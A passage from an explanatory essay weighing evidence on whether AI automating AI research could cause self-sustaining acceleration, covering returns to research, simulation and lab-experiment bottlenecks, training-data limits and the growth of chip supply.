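The 9% figure is the least reliable. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain behind it is very likely an overestimate, because staff were judging their own productivity. The gain is also only in labour, and research needs experiments too. If labour has a weight of one third in research and compute stays fixed, four times the labour raises output by only about 59%, or 2.9% per point, and the strength of the loop falls from 0.6 to about 0.2.

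However, averaging over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the response is increasing, so a low average since early 2025 does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

They also suggest estimating x from spending. Older research on trading training compute for inference compute implies that one ECI point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more AI researchers. Multiplying that by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers gives x. If the share were a fifth, x would be between 0.03 and 0.06. For x to reach 0.15, the share would have to be at least half. Companies don't publish this share, and the method assumes that they divide their budgets efficiently, but the estimate is another reason to suspect that 9% is too high.

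The calculated return to research depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress one uses. The table uses estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, along with their assumption that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | x needed | Loop strength if x is 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | pretraining at small scale | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.2 |
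| 2.5 times | pretraining at frontier scale | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 3 times | pretraining (used in the calibration) | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| 3.5 times | all software | 1.14 | 0.13 | 0.7 |
| 10 times | all software | 2.10 | 0.07 | 1.2 |

The highest estimate would already put the loop above the threshold, and the lowest would put it far below. The assumption about research effort is also doubtful, since the compute OpenAI devotes to coding agents has recently grown much faster than threefold a year. If total research effort has grown that quickly too, the return is lower than the table shows.

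Cunningham and colleagues consider the 6.5 the best measured of the three numbers. But it is based on the effect of more training compute, and better algorithms have the same effect only if they help equally at every scale. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that they help more at some scales than at others.

A compute bottleneck would weaken the loop in two places. If new algorithms help only in larger training runs, they stop improving AI ability when the chips are fixed. If experiments are scarce, greater ability stops increasing research effort. In the production function with equal weights and ρ = −0.5, where the maximum speed-up is 4, 1% more labour initially raises research output by 0.5%. Once labour has grown a hundredfold, another 1% adds only 0.09%. A loop could therefore start above the threshold for acceleration and drop below it as AI labour accumulated, making the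 acceleration temporary.

### Returns to research when compute is fixed

Eth and Davidson estimated r from the history of several kinds of software. The best evidence came from image recognition, where Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4). Other central estimates ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures mostly measure reductions in the compute needed for a fixed task. Eth and Davidson raised them to account for better ways of using a trained model and for abilities that earlier systems lacked, and estimated r at about 1 to 4.

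They then reduced this to about 0.5 to 2 because the available hardware had grown throughout the period. That growth allowed more experiments, and researchers found new easy improvements at each larger scale of computing. Neither benefit would be available with a fixed stock of chips.

The reduction is a judgement, but a simple calculation supports its size. If labour and compute have equal weights and grew equally fast, half of the progress that Eth and Davidson attribute to extra researchers came from extra compute. Removing that half reduces the range from 1–4 to 0.5–2. If compute's weight is two thirds, the range becomes 0.3–1.3, mostly below the threshold. The case for self-sustaining acceleration therefore depends heavily on a correction that nobody has measured directly.

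Eth and Davidson would use a lower figure if progress needs large experiments, and a higher one if laboratories can make substantial progress with better prompts and software around existing models. They also think AI researchers might learn to predict the results of large runs from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. However, predicting how a known recipe behaves at a larger scale is easier than predicting whether a new one will work at that scale.

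### Simulations with constant compute

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) turned these ideas into simulations. Each run starts when a company can replace every human researcher with 30 equally able AI copies, each thinking 30 times faster. From then on, compute stays constant while AI labour grows in proportion to software quality. They drew the uncertain inputs at random from wide ranges and counted how often progress became very fast.

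In 57% of the simulations, software alone produced at least three years of AI progress within one year, and in 18% it produced at least ten. Davidson and Houlden round these figures to about 60% and 20%, and warn against reading anything more precise into them. A year of progress here means what software and growing compute together have recently achieved in a year. Since they credit software with half of that, three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

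Most of these results come from the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that full automation makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. If progress stayed at its initial speed for a year, with no feedback, 60% of the draws would reach the sixfold speed-up needed for three years of progress, and about 17% would reach the twentyfold speed-up needed for ten. These shares are very close to the simulated ones, so the 60% is not a probability of self-sustaining acceleration. The feedback must speed progress up in some runs about as much as it slows it down in others.

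In the median case, progress accelerates for a while and then slows. The return to research starts at 1.2, and each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the one before. Davidson and Houlden assume that the return falls steadily as software nears its ultimate limits, which they place 6 to 16 years of progress away at recent rates. The return drops below 1 about a sixth of the way to those limits, and progress slows from then on. They admit that their estimate of the distance to the limits involves a lot of guesswork. They arrived at it partly by comparing AI training with human learning and then listing ways learning could be more efficient still.

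They reached their median of 1.2 by adjusting the 1.4 for image recognition. They first raised it to about 4 for greater ability and better use of trained models. Then they lowered it to 3 because the supply of experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy gains at new scales. Finally, they lowered it to 1.2 to allow for the easy improvements that people will have made by 2030. The two cuts for fixed compute remove more than half of the return, and the size of the larger one, from 3 to 1.7, is based on just two estimates of progress in image recognition.

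The simulations also assume that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1 (ρ = 0), which means there is no ceiling on the speed-up from adding labour. With Davidson and Houlden's median values for the other inputs, this gives an initial speed-up of about 15 times. If ρ is −0.2, the same labour gives a speed-up of about 7.5, still enough for three years of progress in one if the pace holds. If ρ is −0.5, the speed-up is 3.5, which is not enough. Davidson and Houlden chose a median below 15 for the initial speed-up, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made many of the easy improvements.

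A separate version models those earlier systems by phasing in the speed-up over five years. It raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year to 32%, apparently because it starts with higher returns and more room for improvement.

### Training each successor

Eth and Davidson see the months needed to train each new model as a second obstacle. To avoid this delay, they suggest short rounds of further training on an existing model, changing parts of it directly, or building better software around it. AI researchers might eventually find a way to create new systems without long training.

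A company could also use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. Suppose a run takes two months and better algorithms make training 30 times more efficient. The company could cut the run to 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model. After another 30-fold gain, divided the same way, the run would take about a week. Each model would be less capable than if the company had used the whole gain to improve it.

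Davidson and Houlden tested the effect of retraining in a version of their simulation where training time has to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. In a typical accelerating run, software doubles about five times before its pace doubles, and shorter training adds a sixth doubling. The results hardly changed. The chance of making three years of progress in one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without it. The chance of making ten years of progress in one year was 19% with retraining and 17% without it.

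This version lets training time halve as often as necessary. Real runs have a minimum length, and Ord argues that this rules out infinite ability by a definite date but still allows extremely fast progress. Three years of recent progress corresponds to about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. Achieving that in one year would require each model to gain only 30% over the last if a new one came every two weeks, or more than fivefold if one came every three months. Training time is therefore a strong argument against the most extreme forecasts. If shorter runs still produce good models, it is a much weaker argument against a few years of progress happening in a single year.

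### Cheaper AI labour and more capable AI labour

All the models so far use a single number for the quality of AI, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) rejects that implication. He doubts that any number of first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

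Tadepalli divides research into many complementary tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much AI work a chip produces on them. Doing the same task better with the same compute counts as efficiency, so "capability" has a narrower meaning here than usual.

Efficiency alone can't keep AI development accelerating, because the tasks that only humans can do limit research output. With Tadepalli's preferred elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.61, unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks would raise research output at most about 6-fold. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. The limits are this high partly because human researchers can move to the tasks that AI can't do.

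To keep accelerating its research on a fixed stock of chips, a company needs AI that can do more of the work and also uses less compute for each task. Greater capability alone isn't enough, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. If the chips can supply three times as much labour as the company's human staff, total research output can't exceed four times what the staff could produce alone, however many tasks AI learns.

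Each requirement has its own return, which must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency at 1.07 by dividing the growth rate of AI efficiency (0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale) by that of research staff (0.86). For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work, according to his estimate of how research work is spread across tasks of different lengths. He attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to software and gets a return on capability of 3.45.

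Both central estimates exceed 1, but they are very uncertain. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from ranges based on published estimates, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. He says the 49% figure is not the probability of an explosion, since he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of draws, so it is the more likely obstacle.

The rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs together. One of Tadepalli's sources estimates it at 1.17 a year, based on falling prices for running models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate only 0.09 for gains that don't depend on scale. If that figure applies to a company with fixed chips, the return on efficiency is about 0.1, and the loop fails no matter how capable the AI becomes.

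Tadepalli's result is more favourable than the 0.6 from Cunningham and colleagues partly because his condition describes where the loop would end up if AI kept taking over a larger share of tasks. The 0.6 describes how much recent models have helped research while people still did most of it, and a loop that is weak at that stage can become strong later.

But Tadepalli's model explicitly covers only the chips that run AI researchers, not bottlenecks in experimental or training compute. Suppose running experiments is a fifth of research, stays at its present level, and complements the other tasks as strongly as they complement one another. By a rough extension of his formula, even unlimited labour on everything else would then raise research output only about 12-fold. Better algorithms could raise that limit by reducing the compute experiments need, if smaller or more efficient experiments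 were still informative. In a complete model, continued acceleration would therefore also require experiments to improve fast enough, which the 49% figure does not account for.

### Two sceptical cases

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, argued on the blog Noahpinion in September 2026 that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a present strength of 0.1 to 0.2. The main calibration by Cunningham and colleagues gives 0.6, which would need to rise by about 70%. With labour's weight at one third, however, their figures give about 0.2, at the top of Naam's range. His estimate is therefore plausible if experimental compute matters a great deal. Even so, sustained acceleration may still not be far away, because the response of research to AI ability may be rising quickly.

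Naam expects AI to do research autonomously at some point, but doubts that this will produce runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough. He associates a runaway loop with accelerating returns, and the earlier stages with diminishing returns. If he means the returns to each unit of research, the toy model is a counterexample. In that model, each improvement takes more work than the last, but progress still accelerates when the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

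Naam's evidence from OpenAI's research is harder to answer. OpenAI's models completed research tasks with 80% reliability only when the tasks would take a person about 15 minutes or less. On METR's coding benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview reached the same reliability on tasks of up to three hours. Naam concludes that real research is at least ten times harder than the benchmarks suggest.

Tadepalli's condition depends on how fast the horizon grows, so a lower starting point would not by itself violate it. If real research horizons were 16 times shorter than benchmark ones but doubled every 131 days, as METR's have since 2023, they would lag about a year and a half behind. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's July results were similar to the average for January to July. With a doubling time of 131 days, the July horizon should have been about 50% longer than that average. If real research horizons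 aren't growing, the return on capability is zero and the loop can't sustain itself.

Seven months of data can't settle this. With Tadepalli's other central estimates, the horizon needs to double only about every 15 months. At that rate, the July horizon would have been only about 14% above the average, a difference that such a rough measure could easily miss. Researchers may also have assigned harder tasks as the models improved.

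In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert (2026) expects AI to become central to its own development, but with friction keeping progress closer to linear than exponential. He says recursive self-improvement assumes a closed loop in which each model yields bigger improvements than the last and nothing is lost along the way. He thinks a company will see more loss and repetition as it applies more agents and compute to a problem.

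Progress can accelerate even when adding parallel researchers helps only a little. Davidson and Houlden assume that doubling their number raises the pace of progress by only about 23%, and many of their simulated runs still accelerate. Improvements can also stay the same size. In the toy model, every improvement is a doubling, and progress accelerates because the doublings come sooner. Acceleration can also begin before AI does all of the research, as in Tadepalli's model, which always leaves some tasks to humans.

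Lambert's forecast of a straight line also depends on the scale, which he does not specify. The ECI rises by a fixed number of points each time compute or algorithmic efficiency doubles, so steady exponential growth in efficiency appears as a straight line. An upward curve would mean faster-than-exponential growth in the underlying inputs. A straight line on the ECI would therefore be compatible with very rapid progress.

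Lambert's stronger argument is that AI can automate only a narrow part of research. AI agents can already run experiments to lower a single measure of error, but a model with lower error isn't always more useful. He says the best researchers make many ideas work together, and he doubts that skill at improving one number will lead to that ability. He also says that more than 90% of the challenge in post-training, the work done on a model after its main training, is getting the last 1% to 3% of performance without damaging other abilities.

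If he is right, AI could quickly exhaust the gains in the parts of model-building that are easy to measure, then have to wait for people to combine them. This would be the growth spurt in which only one of two processes improves, and it could happen even with plenty of chips. Scarce compute would make the delay worse, because testing whether many changes work together usually takes a larger experiment than testing one of them.

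## Data and physical experiments that cannot be simulated cheaply

Lambert's objection concerns work whose results are hard to measure, and many such results come from outside the computer. An AI with an idea for a faster program can run the program and time it. If it has an idea for a drug, someone has to grow cells, treat animals and follow patients, and the biology doesn't speed up when the AI thinks faster. AI models also need data about people and the physical world, some of which takes a long time to collect.

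### When a computer can run the test

In some fields, the test is itself a computation. The rules of chess determine everything that can happen in a game, so a program that plays against itself is playing real chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered the game in four hours this way, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. A program can also check each line of a proof or run tests on new code. Most experiments in AI research are computations too, because a small model trained on a computer is a real model.

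In robotics and parts of chemistry, simulators exist but may be inaccurate. For example, a simulation of a robot hand lifting a jelly depends on the values entered for the jelly's weight, stiffness and friction. If those values are wrong, a program can learn a grip that works only in the simulation. Researchers therefore have to measure the real jelly before they build the simulation, and try some real lifts afterwards.

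Nobody has an adequate simulator for most drug trials or for much of biology. To predict whether a drug will help patients, a program would have to represent the drug's effects on thousands of kinds of molecules, in many organs, and in people who differ from one another. Biologists have not measured most of those effects.

The cartoon chamber in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* speeds up everything inside it, including physical experiments. An engineer could use it to test whether a disk stays readable for 10,000 years, and only 10,000 days, or about 27 years, would pass outside. An AI running at 365 times human speed would lack this advantage because the disk would still age at the normal rate.

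### Why simulating matter can cost more than testing it

An exact simulation of matter has to follow quantum mechanics, and the computing resources it needs grow exponentially with the number of particles. If each particle can be in one of two states, the simulation has to store a number for every combination of states. That makes 2^n numbers for n particles, so each added particle doubles the total. Thirty particles require about a billion numbers, and 50 require about 10^15. At 16 bytes per number, 50 particles would fill 18 million gigabytes, while a chemist can mix far more particles than that in a test tube for a few dollars.

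Chemists therefore use approximations, but the accurate ones still take a lot of computation. The computation needed for one widely trusted method grows with the seventh power of the molecule's size, so a molecule twice as large takes 128 times as much.

A method that needs less computation treats atoms as small balls on springs and calculates the forces between them. It has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), because atoms vibrate almost that fast. A protein that takes a millisecond to fold needs about 10^12 of these steps. If each step takes a computer a tenth of a millisecond, the simulation takes about three years. Extra chips can share the work within a step, but each step has to wait for the previous one. This is why Gwern lists protein folding among the few problems that would suit a computer inside the chamber.

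A learned simulator avoids these steps by predicting the outcome from past examples. AlphaFold, another DeepMind program, predicts a protein's shape without simulating how it folds. It could learn to do this because laboratories had spent decades measuring the shapes of around 100,000 proteins. A program has little to learn from where laboratories have taken few measurements, and it also learns any error that the measurements share.

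Even an imperfect simulator can greatly reduce the number of laboratory tests. Suppose one candidate drug in 1,000 works, and a learned simulator classifies 95% of candidates correctly. Given 1,000 candidates, it will probably select the good one along with about 50 bad ones, so the laboratory has to test about 51 candidates instead of 1,000.

However, running the same simulator faster does not make it more accurate. An AI researcher could use it to screen a billion candidates and pick the one with the highest score, but screening more candidates makes it more likely that the highest score is due to a simulator error. At some point, the laboratory gains more from taking another real measurement than from running more simulations.

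### Robots in simulation and on a real table

Robotics researchers can measure a simulator's errors by setting up the same task in simulation and in the real world. In *LLM4Robot-Bench*, Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026) did this for 16 household tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlling two robot arms. They weighed the objects and adjusted the simulated friction until objects slid as they did on the real table. They also tuned the softness of a simulated orange and jelly to match how the real ones deformed.

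Astra attempted each task three times in reality and three times in simulation, and succeeded in 45.8% of the real attempts and 41.7% of the simulated ones. On the easiest group of tasks, which included nesting cups, it succeeded 80% of the time in reality and 67% in simulation. The hardest group, which included unscrewing a bottle cap, required it to let go and grip again partway through, and it failed every attempt in both settings.

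The number of successes was the same in both settings for ten of the 16 tasks and differed by one for the rest. But on seven of those ten tasks Astra failed every attempt, and a poor simulator could have produced those failures too. With three attempts per task, the experiment could also miss fairly large differences. The result supports using the simulator to find out which kinds of tasks Astra can do, but it doesn't show that the simulator can predict a success rate precisely.

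*SO-101 Bench* (2026) tested five robot-control programs on the same 45 arrangements of objects, in simulation and on a real robot. The simulator ranked all five in the correct order, but every program did better in simulation. A laboratory could therefore use this simulator to choose a program, but would need the real robot to learn how often the program fails. Small improvements are also hard to confirm on a real robot. The best program succeeded in 29 of 45 real attempts and the program it was built on succeeded in 24, a difference that could easily be chance. One real attempt took more than nine minutes, so running enough of them to be sure would take a lot of robot time.

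Robots can also learn from simulated practice. *MolmoB0T* (2026) generated 1.7 million simulated demonstrations and trained robot-control programs on them without any real robot data. The best program succeeded in 79.2% of 120 real-world pick-and-place attempts, compared with 39.2% for a leading rival trained on more than 10,000 hours of real robot data. The simulated data accounts for only part of this lead, because a program with an older design trained on the same kind of data reached 46.5%.

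The same project shows where simulated practice helps less. A program that opened doors in 77.7% of simulated attempts opened only two out of nine real ones, although faulty hardware contributed to the failures. Adding more types of objects to the training data kept improving results in simulation, but real performance soon stopped rising, so a laboratory that measured only simulated results would have kept adding objects without improving the robot. The project also left out soft objects and tasks that depend on delicate contact, because these could not be simulated accurately enough.

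Other results vary widely. The best of five programs in *AffordSim* (2026), all trained only in simulation, succeeded in 25% of real attempts at tasks such as pouring and hanging up a mug. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid robot learned about as well from 100 simulated demonstrations as from 100 real ones. With 800 simulated demonstrations, its success rate in unfamiliar arrangements rose to 69%, compared with 23% for the 100 real ones. Simulated practice seems to help mainly because researchers can produce much more of it, and extra chips and fast AI researchers would increase that advantage. The advantage is smallest for soft objects and difficult contact, where researchers still lack a good simulator.

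### A hundred rounds of design and testing

Suppose a laboratory improves a material over 100 rounds. In each round, a researcher spends seven days designing a new version and the laboratory spends seven days testing it. Each design depends on the last result, so the project takes 1,400 days. If an AI researcher designs 365 times faster, each design takes about 28 minutes, but each test still takes a week, so the project takes about 702 days. This is an example of Amdahl's law, since half of the original work still runs at its old speed.

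The laboratory can go faster by testing several versions at once. The table assumes enough copies of the AI to design every version in a batch at the same time.

| Schedule | Rounds of learning | Days | Testing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human designer, one test at a time | 100 | 1,400 | 1 |
| AI designer at 365×, one test at a time | 100 | 702 | 1 |
| AI designers at 365×, ten tests at a time | 10 | 70 | 10 |
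| AI designers at 365×, all tests at once | 1 | 7 | 100 |

Running 100 tests in ten batches of ten takes only 70 days, but the laboratory needs ten times the equipment it would need to run one test at a time, and the AI can't use one result to improve the other nine designs in the same batch. It may therefore need more than 100 tests to find an equally good material.

Suppose a laboratory is looking for the best of 1,024 furnace temperatures, and each week-long test shows only whether the best temperature is higher than the one tested. With one test a week, it can halve the range each time and finish in ten weeks. With ten tests a week, it can divide the range into eleven parts each time and finish in three weeks. Ten times the equipment makes the search only about 3.3 times faster and uses nearly three times as many samples.

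An automated laboratory, where robots handle the samples and an AI chooses the next test, can shorten the tests as well. Suppose two of the seven days go to preparing samples and waiting for a technician, and the other five to heating the material in a furnace. Robots that work around the clock might eliminate the first two days, and 100 rounds would then take about 502 days. The robots would also make it easier to run tests in parallel, but they could not shorten the five days in the furnace. To shorten those, the laboratory would need a quick measurement that predicts the slow one, and it would have to make both measurements on many samples to find out whether the quick one is reliable.

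### The enzyme search of September 2026

Anthropic opened a biology laboratory in 2026, and the lab's first result came from a project in which AI did the searching and people did the physical work. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the result as a discovery Claude made with only high-level direction from scientists.

*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents searched public DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In roughly 21 hours, they examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes and narrowed some 3,500 candidate systems to 20. One agent noticed that, in viruses that infect bacteria, the gene for one of the enzymes was near a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The arrangement resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence system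 that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Biologists already knew about the enzyme, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, but Anthropic claims that Claude was the first to recognise the repeats and a partner protein as parts of a larger system.

The search used about 210 million tokens, which would cost roughly $5,000 at $25 per million. Anthropic says the same search would have taken an expert weeks or even months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Human scientists then carried out all the laboratory experiments. They found that the repeats produce a series of short RNA molecules, but nobody yet knows what the system does. AI made the search fast and cheap, but working out the system's function still depends on experiments that run at ordinary speed.

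Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed that Claude had made the discovery on its own. He and his colleagues had studied the same systems for four years without publishing their findings, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). They had used Claude during much of that work, and Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on drafts he had shared of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them.

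The New York Times, which first published the article, reviewed messages and other documents that seemed to show Claude's extensive involvement in Mestre's research. They support his account of what he shared but do not show that the information reached the agents. Mestre says that it could be a coincidence and that nobody can be sure without looking more closely at what the agents did. Another scientist in the field, Seth Shipman, said that many of his colleagues already knew about these systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system.

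The dispute affects how much acceleration we can infer from the case. If the agents worked from public databases alone, 21 hours of computation replaced weeks or months of expert searching. But if Mestre's findings helped them, some of his group's four years of work should count towards the time the discovery took.

### Fewer experiments through better reasoning

A better researcher might not need 100 rounds to improve the material. If an AI understood it well enough to finish in 20, the project would take about 140 days with no extra equipment, five times faster than the 702 days in the table. The AI would still learn from every result before planning the next test.

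Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* provides some evidence that AI can reduce the number of physical tests needed to find a successful design. Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 designed proteins for 15 targets with minimal human involvement after the first prompt, and more than 20% of the designs succeeded. At a 20% success rate, a laboratory needs an average of five tests per success, compared with 50 if its previous methods had succeeded only 2% of the time.

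Success rates varied widely around that average, from 0% for some targets to 90% for others. When 90% of designs work, the first test usually succeeds, so better reasoning could save very few tests. Where every design failed, the designers were missing something about the target, and more designs of the same kind would probably fail too. Many targets were also standard ones that other researchers had studied extensively, so earlier experiments may have helped Claude succeed.

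In the enzyme search, the agents could check one prediction without waiting for a new experiment. They retrieved the raw data from a 2022 experiment that had recorded the RNA molecules in an infected microbe, and found high levels of the RNA that their hypothesis predicted. Public databases probably contain many more measurements that nobody has fully analysed. A fast AI could analyse these quickly, but after that it would depend on new measurements.

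Better reasoning also saves much less time when tests already run in parallel. Suppose ten companies each test a different drug in simultaneous six-year trials, and only one drug works. Knowing which one in advance would save the other nine companies the cost of a failed trial, but patients would still wait six years for the drug that works. The wait would shorten only if researchers would otherwise have tested the drugs one after another, or if they found an early sign that reliably predicted the final result.

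This makes the reply strongest for long series of short experiments, such as designing proteins or adjusting a material, and weakest where a single unavoidable test takes years. Software research has few such tests, so slow physical experiments mostly limit what AI can achieve elsewhere, including in developing better chips. AI's need for data could slow software research more directly.

### Where AI gets its training data

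AI companies already make much of their own training data in fields where a computer can check the answers. One model writes and attempts many maths problems, an automatic checker throws out the wrong answers, and the next model learns from the rest. This works because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. If a model solves a kind of problem in 10% of its attempts, 100 attempts with a perfect checker give about ten correct solutions, and more chips allow more attempts and so more solutions.

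With an imperfect checker, the method gets worse as the problems get harder. If the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, the same 100 attempts give ten correct solutions and four or five wrong ones. If the model solves only 1% of the problems it attempts, they give one correct solution and about five wrong ones, so the next model would learn mostly from mistakes. Automatic checkers are extremely reliable for formal proofs, but nobody has one for legal advice or for choosing which research project to spend the next year on.

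Companies also build practice environments in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds these environments for AI developers, told Transformer that a shortage of human experts seriously limits the work. To build an environment that teaches a model to resist hidden malicious instructions, his company needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and there aren't many of them. He warns that trying to expand too fast produces poor environments.

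Davidson doubts that data will hold AI back for long. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, with far less data than the self-driving company Waymo needed, which shows that learning can be much more efficient. He expects AI researchers to match that efficiency fairly quickly. A model that could quickly pick up law, computer games and drug prediction would probably have a general ability to learn, and might then need only a small amount of human data to show that this ability also works in the physical world. Davidson also points to the billions of dollars a year companies now spend on outside data, and expects the market to overcome any shortage.

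The comparison with a teenager overstates how efficiently people learn, because the 20 hours come after about 100,000 waking hours of seeing and moving. Even so, someone who spent all of those hours reading at 250 words a minute would get through about 1.5 billion words, while large language models learn from trillions. Davidson is right that there is a lot of room for improvement. Human learning is evidence that such efficiency is possible, but not that AI researchers could discover how to achieve it within months or with the chips they have.

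Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks the need for data will slow an intelligence explosion, partly because AI research takes skills that nobody has written down. Researchers rely largely on experience to judge experiments, coordinate many projects and run huge computing clusters. A more efficient learner can't learn from data that doesn't exist. Reed expects that collecting enough recordings would take months even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud. The first attempt to train on the recordings would probably fail, and many such delays could add years.

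Reed's argument is strongest for skills with slow feedback. A million AI assistants working for a day could produce a million examples of a day's work, but no example of how a year-long project turned out. Developers would have to wait for the outcome, or find an earlier sign of success and check that it was reliable. For skills with quick feedback, such as fixing a bug, wider use of AI could produce new data very fast.

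Cunningham and colleagues say data could be a bottleneck but give reasons it might ease. Better filtering of pretraining text seems to give a one-time boost. Data for later training may be easier to keep producing, because companies are only beginning to learn how to build good practice environments and AI could help design them. More capable AI could also bring in more revenue to spend on data, although that cycle depends on customers and contracts and would be slower than one inside a laboratory.

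### Narrow acceleration and broad progress

AI could therefore improve quickly at AI research while improving slowly at much else. Cunningham and colleagues represent this by splitting AI capability into narrow capability, which helps AI find better algorithms, and broad capability, which makes it useful in the rest of the economy. Better algorithms improve both, but only narrow capability feeds back into research, so this loop can keep accelerating even if broad capability hardly improves.

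Broad capability accelerates too only if enough of the progress in algorithms carries over to it. Call the percentage gain in broad capability from 1% better algorithms the pass-through. The condition is then

response of new improvements to better algorithms + change in pass-through > 1

The first term is the percentage increase in the output of new improvements when algorithms get 1% better, counting every route through the loop. The second is the percentage change in the pass-through from the same improvement, which is negative if the pass-through shrinks.

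Suppose the first term is 1.2, so progress in algorithms accelerates, and the second is −0.3. Their sum, 0.9, is below the threshold. When algorithms are about 1,000 times better, they are improving four times as fast as at the start, but the pass-through has fallen to an eighth of its initial value, so broad capability is improving only half as fast as at the start. If the second term were −0.1, the pass-through would have fallen only to a half, and broad capability would be improving twice as fast as at the start.

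Nobody has measured how the pass-through changes. Cunningham and colleagues think it could fall if AI surpasses people at improving algorithms but lacks the data to surpass them at other practical work. They find this plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. AI could then solve old puzzles in mathematics and advance computational chemistry, while messier fields progress slowly.

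Current systems already have uneven abilities. Claude Mythos Preview far outdoes skilled people at speeding up a small training program, while GPT-6 Astra failed all 12 real attempts at the hardest tasks in the robot tests by Yu and colleagues. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Astra had no practice on the tasks and no sensors to measure its grip force. It also describes abilities at one moment, whereas the model concerns how fast they grow.

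The division between narrow and broad capability may not last either. A system that is good only at improving algorithms might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples, or to keep learning while people use them. Davidson expects this kind of efficient learning, which could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI researchers might keep improving benchmark scores without such a breakthrough. The result might then be only a growth spurt, because later improvements would depend on judgement that the AI had never learned.

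## How quickly the stock of computing power can grow

A software intelligence explosion needs no new hardware, so most of the models so far hold the number of chips fixed. But companies keep buying chips, and AI may help them get more. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, distinguish three feedback loops. In the first, AI writes better software for existing chips; in the second, it designs better chips; and in the third, AI and robots build more chips.

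### From weeks to years

A software improvement can reach every chip a company owns within weeks, but a new chip takes years to design and produce. Nvidia announced its Rubin generation in June 2024 and began shipping it about two years later. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales as of the quarter that ended in July 2026. AI could shorten design, but a wafer still spends months in the factory. Suppose a chip takes 24 months to design and 12 months to test and bring into production. If AI makes design ten times faster, the total falls from 36 months to about 14, so new generations arrive 2.5 times as often.

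A better chip design improves only the chips made after it, but this limitation matters less when the stock is growing quickly. If the stock triples in a year, two thirds of the chips at the end of that year are new. If each new chip is also twice as fast as the old ones, total capacity grows fivefold instead of threefold.

Increasing chip production takes longest when it requires new factories. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. Building a new power line can take as long. Existing factories can increase output sooner. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The newer chips were also more powerful, so the total computing power shipped doubled.

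Chan and colleagues point out that better chips have long powered the tools that engineers use to design the next ones. Ord mentions that Solomonoff and Moravec modelled intelligence explosions decades ago in which AI labour speeds up the improvement of chips. Ord's point about generation time applies strongly to these hardware loops, because a loop that takes two years to complete can bring a lot of growth but not a sudden explosion.

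### Growth up to late 2026

Josh You and colleagues at Epoch AI estimate that the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. They fitted this trend to the computing power sold each quarter, and the total stock grows at the same rate only if sales keep growing steadily. Some of the chips they count may not yet be installed in a data centre.

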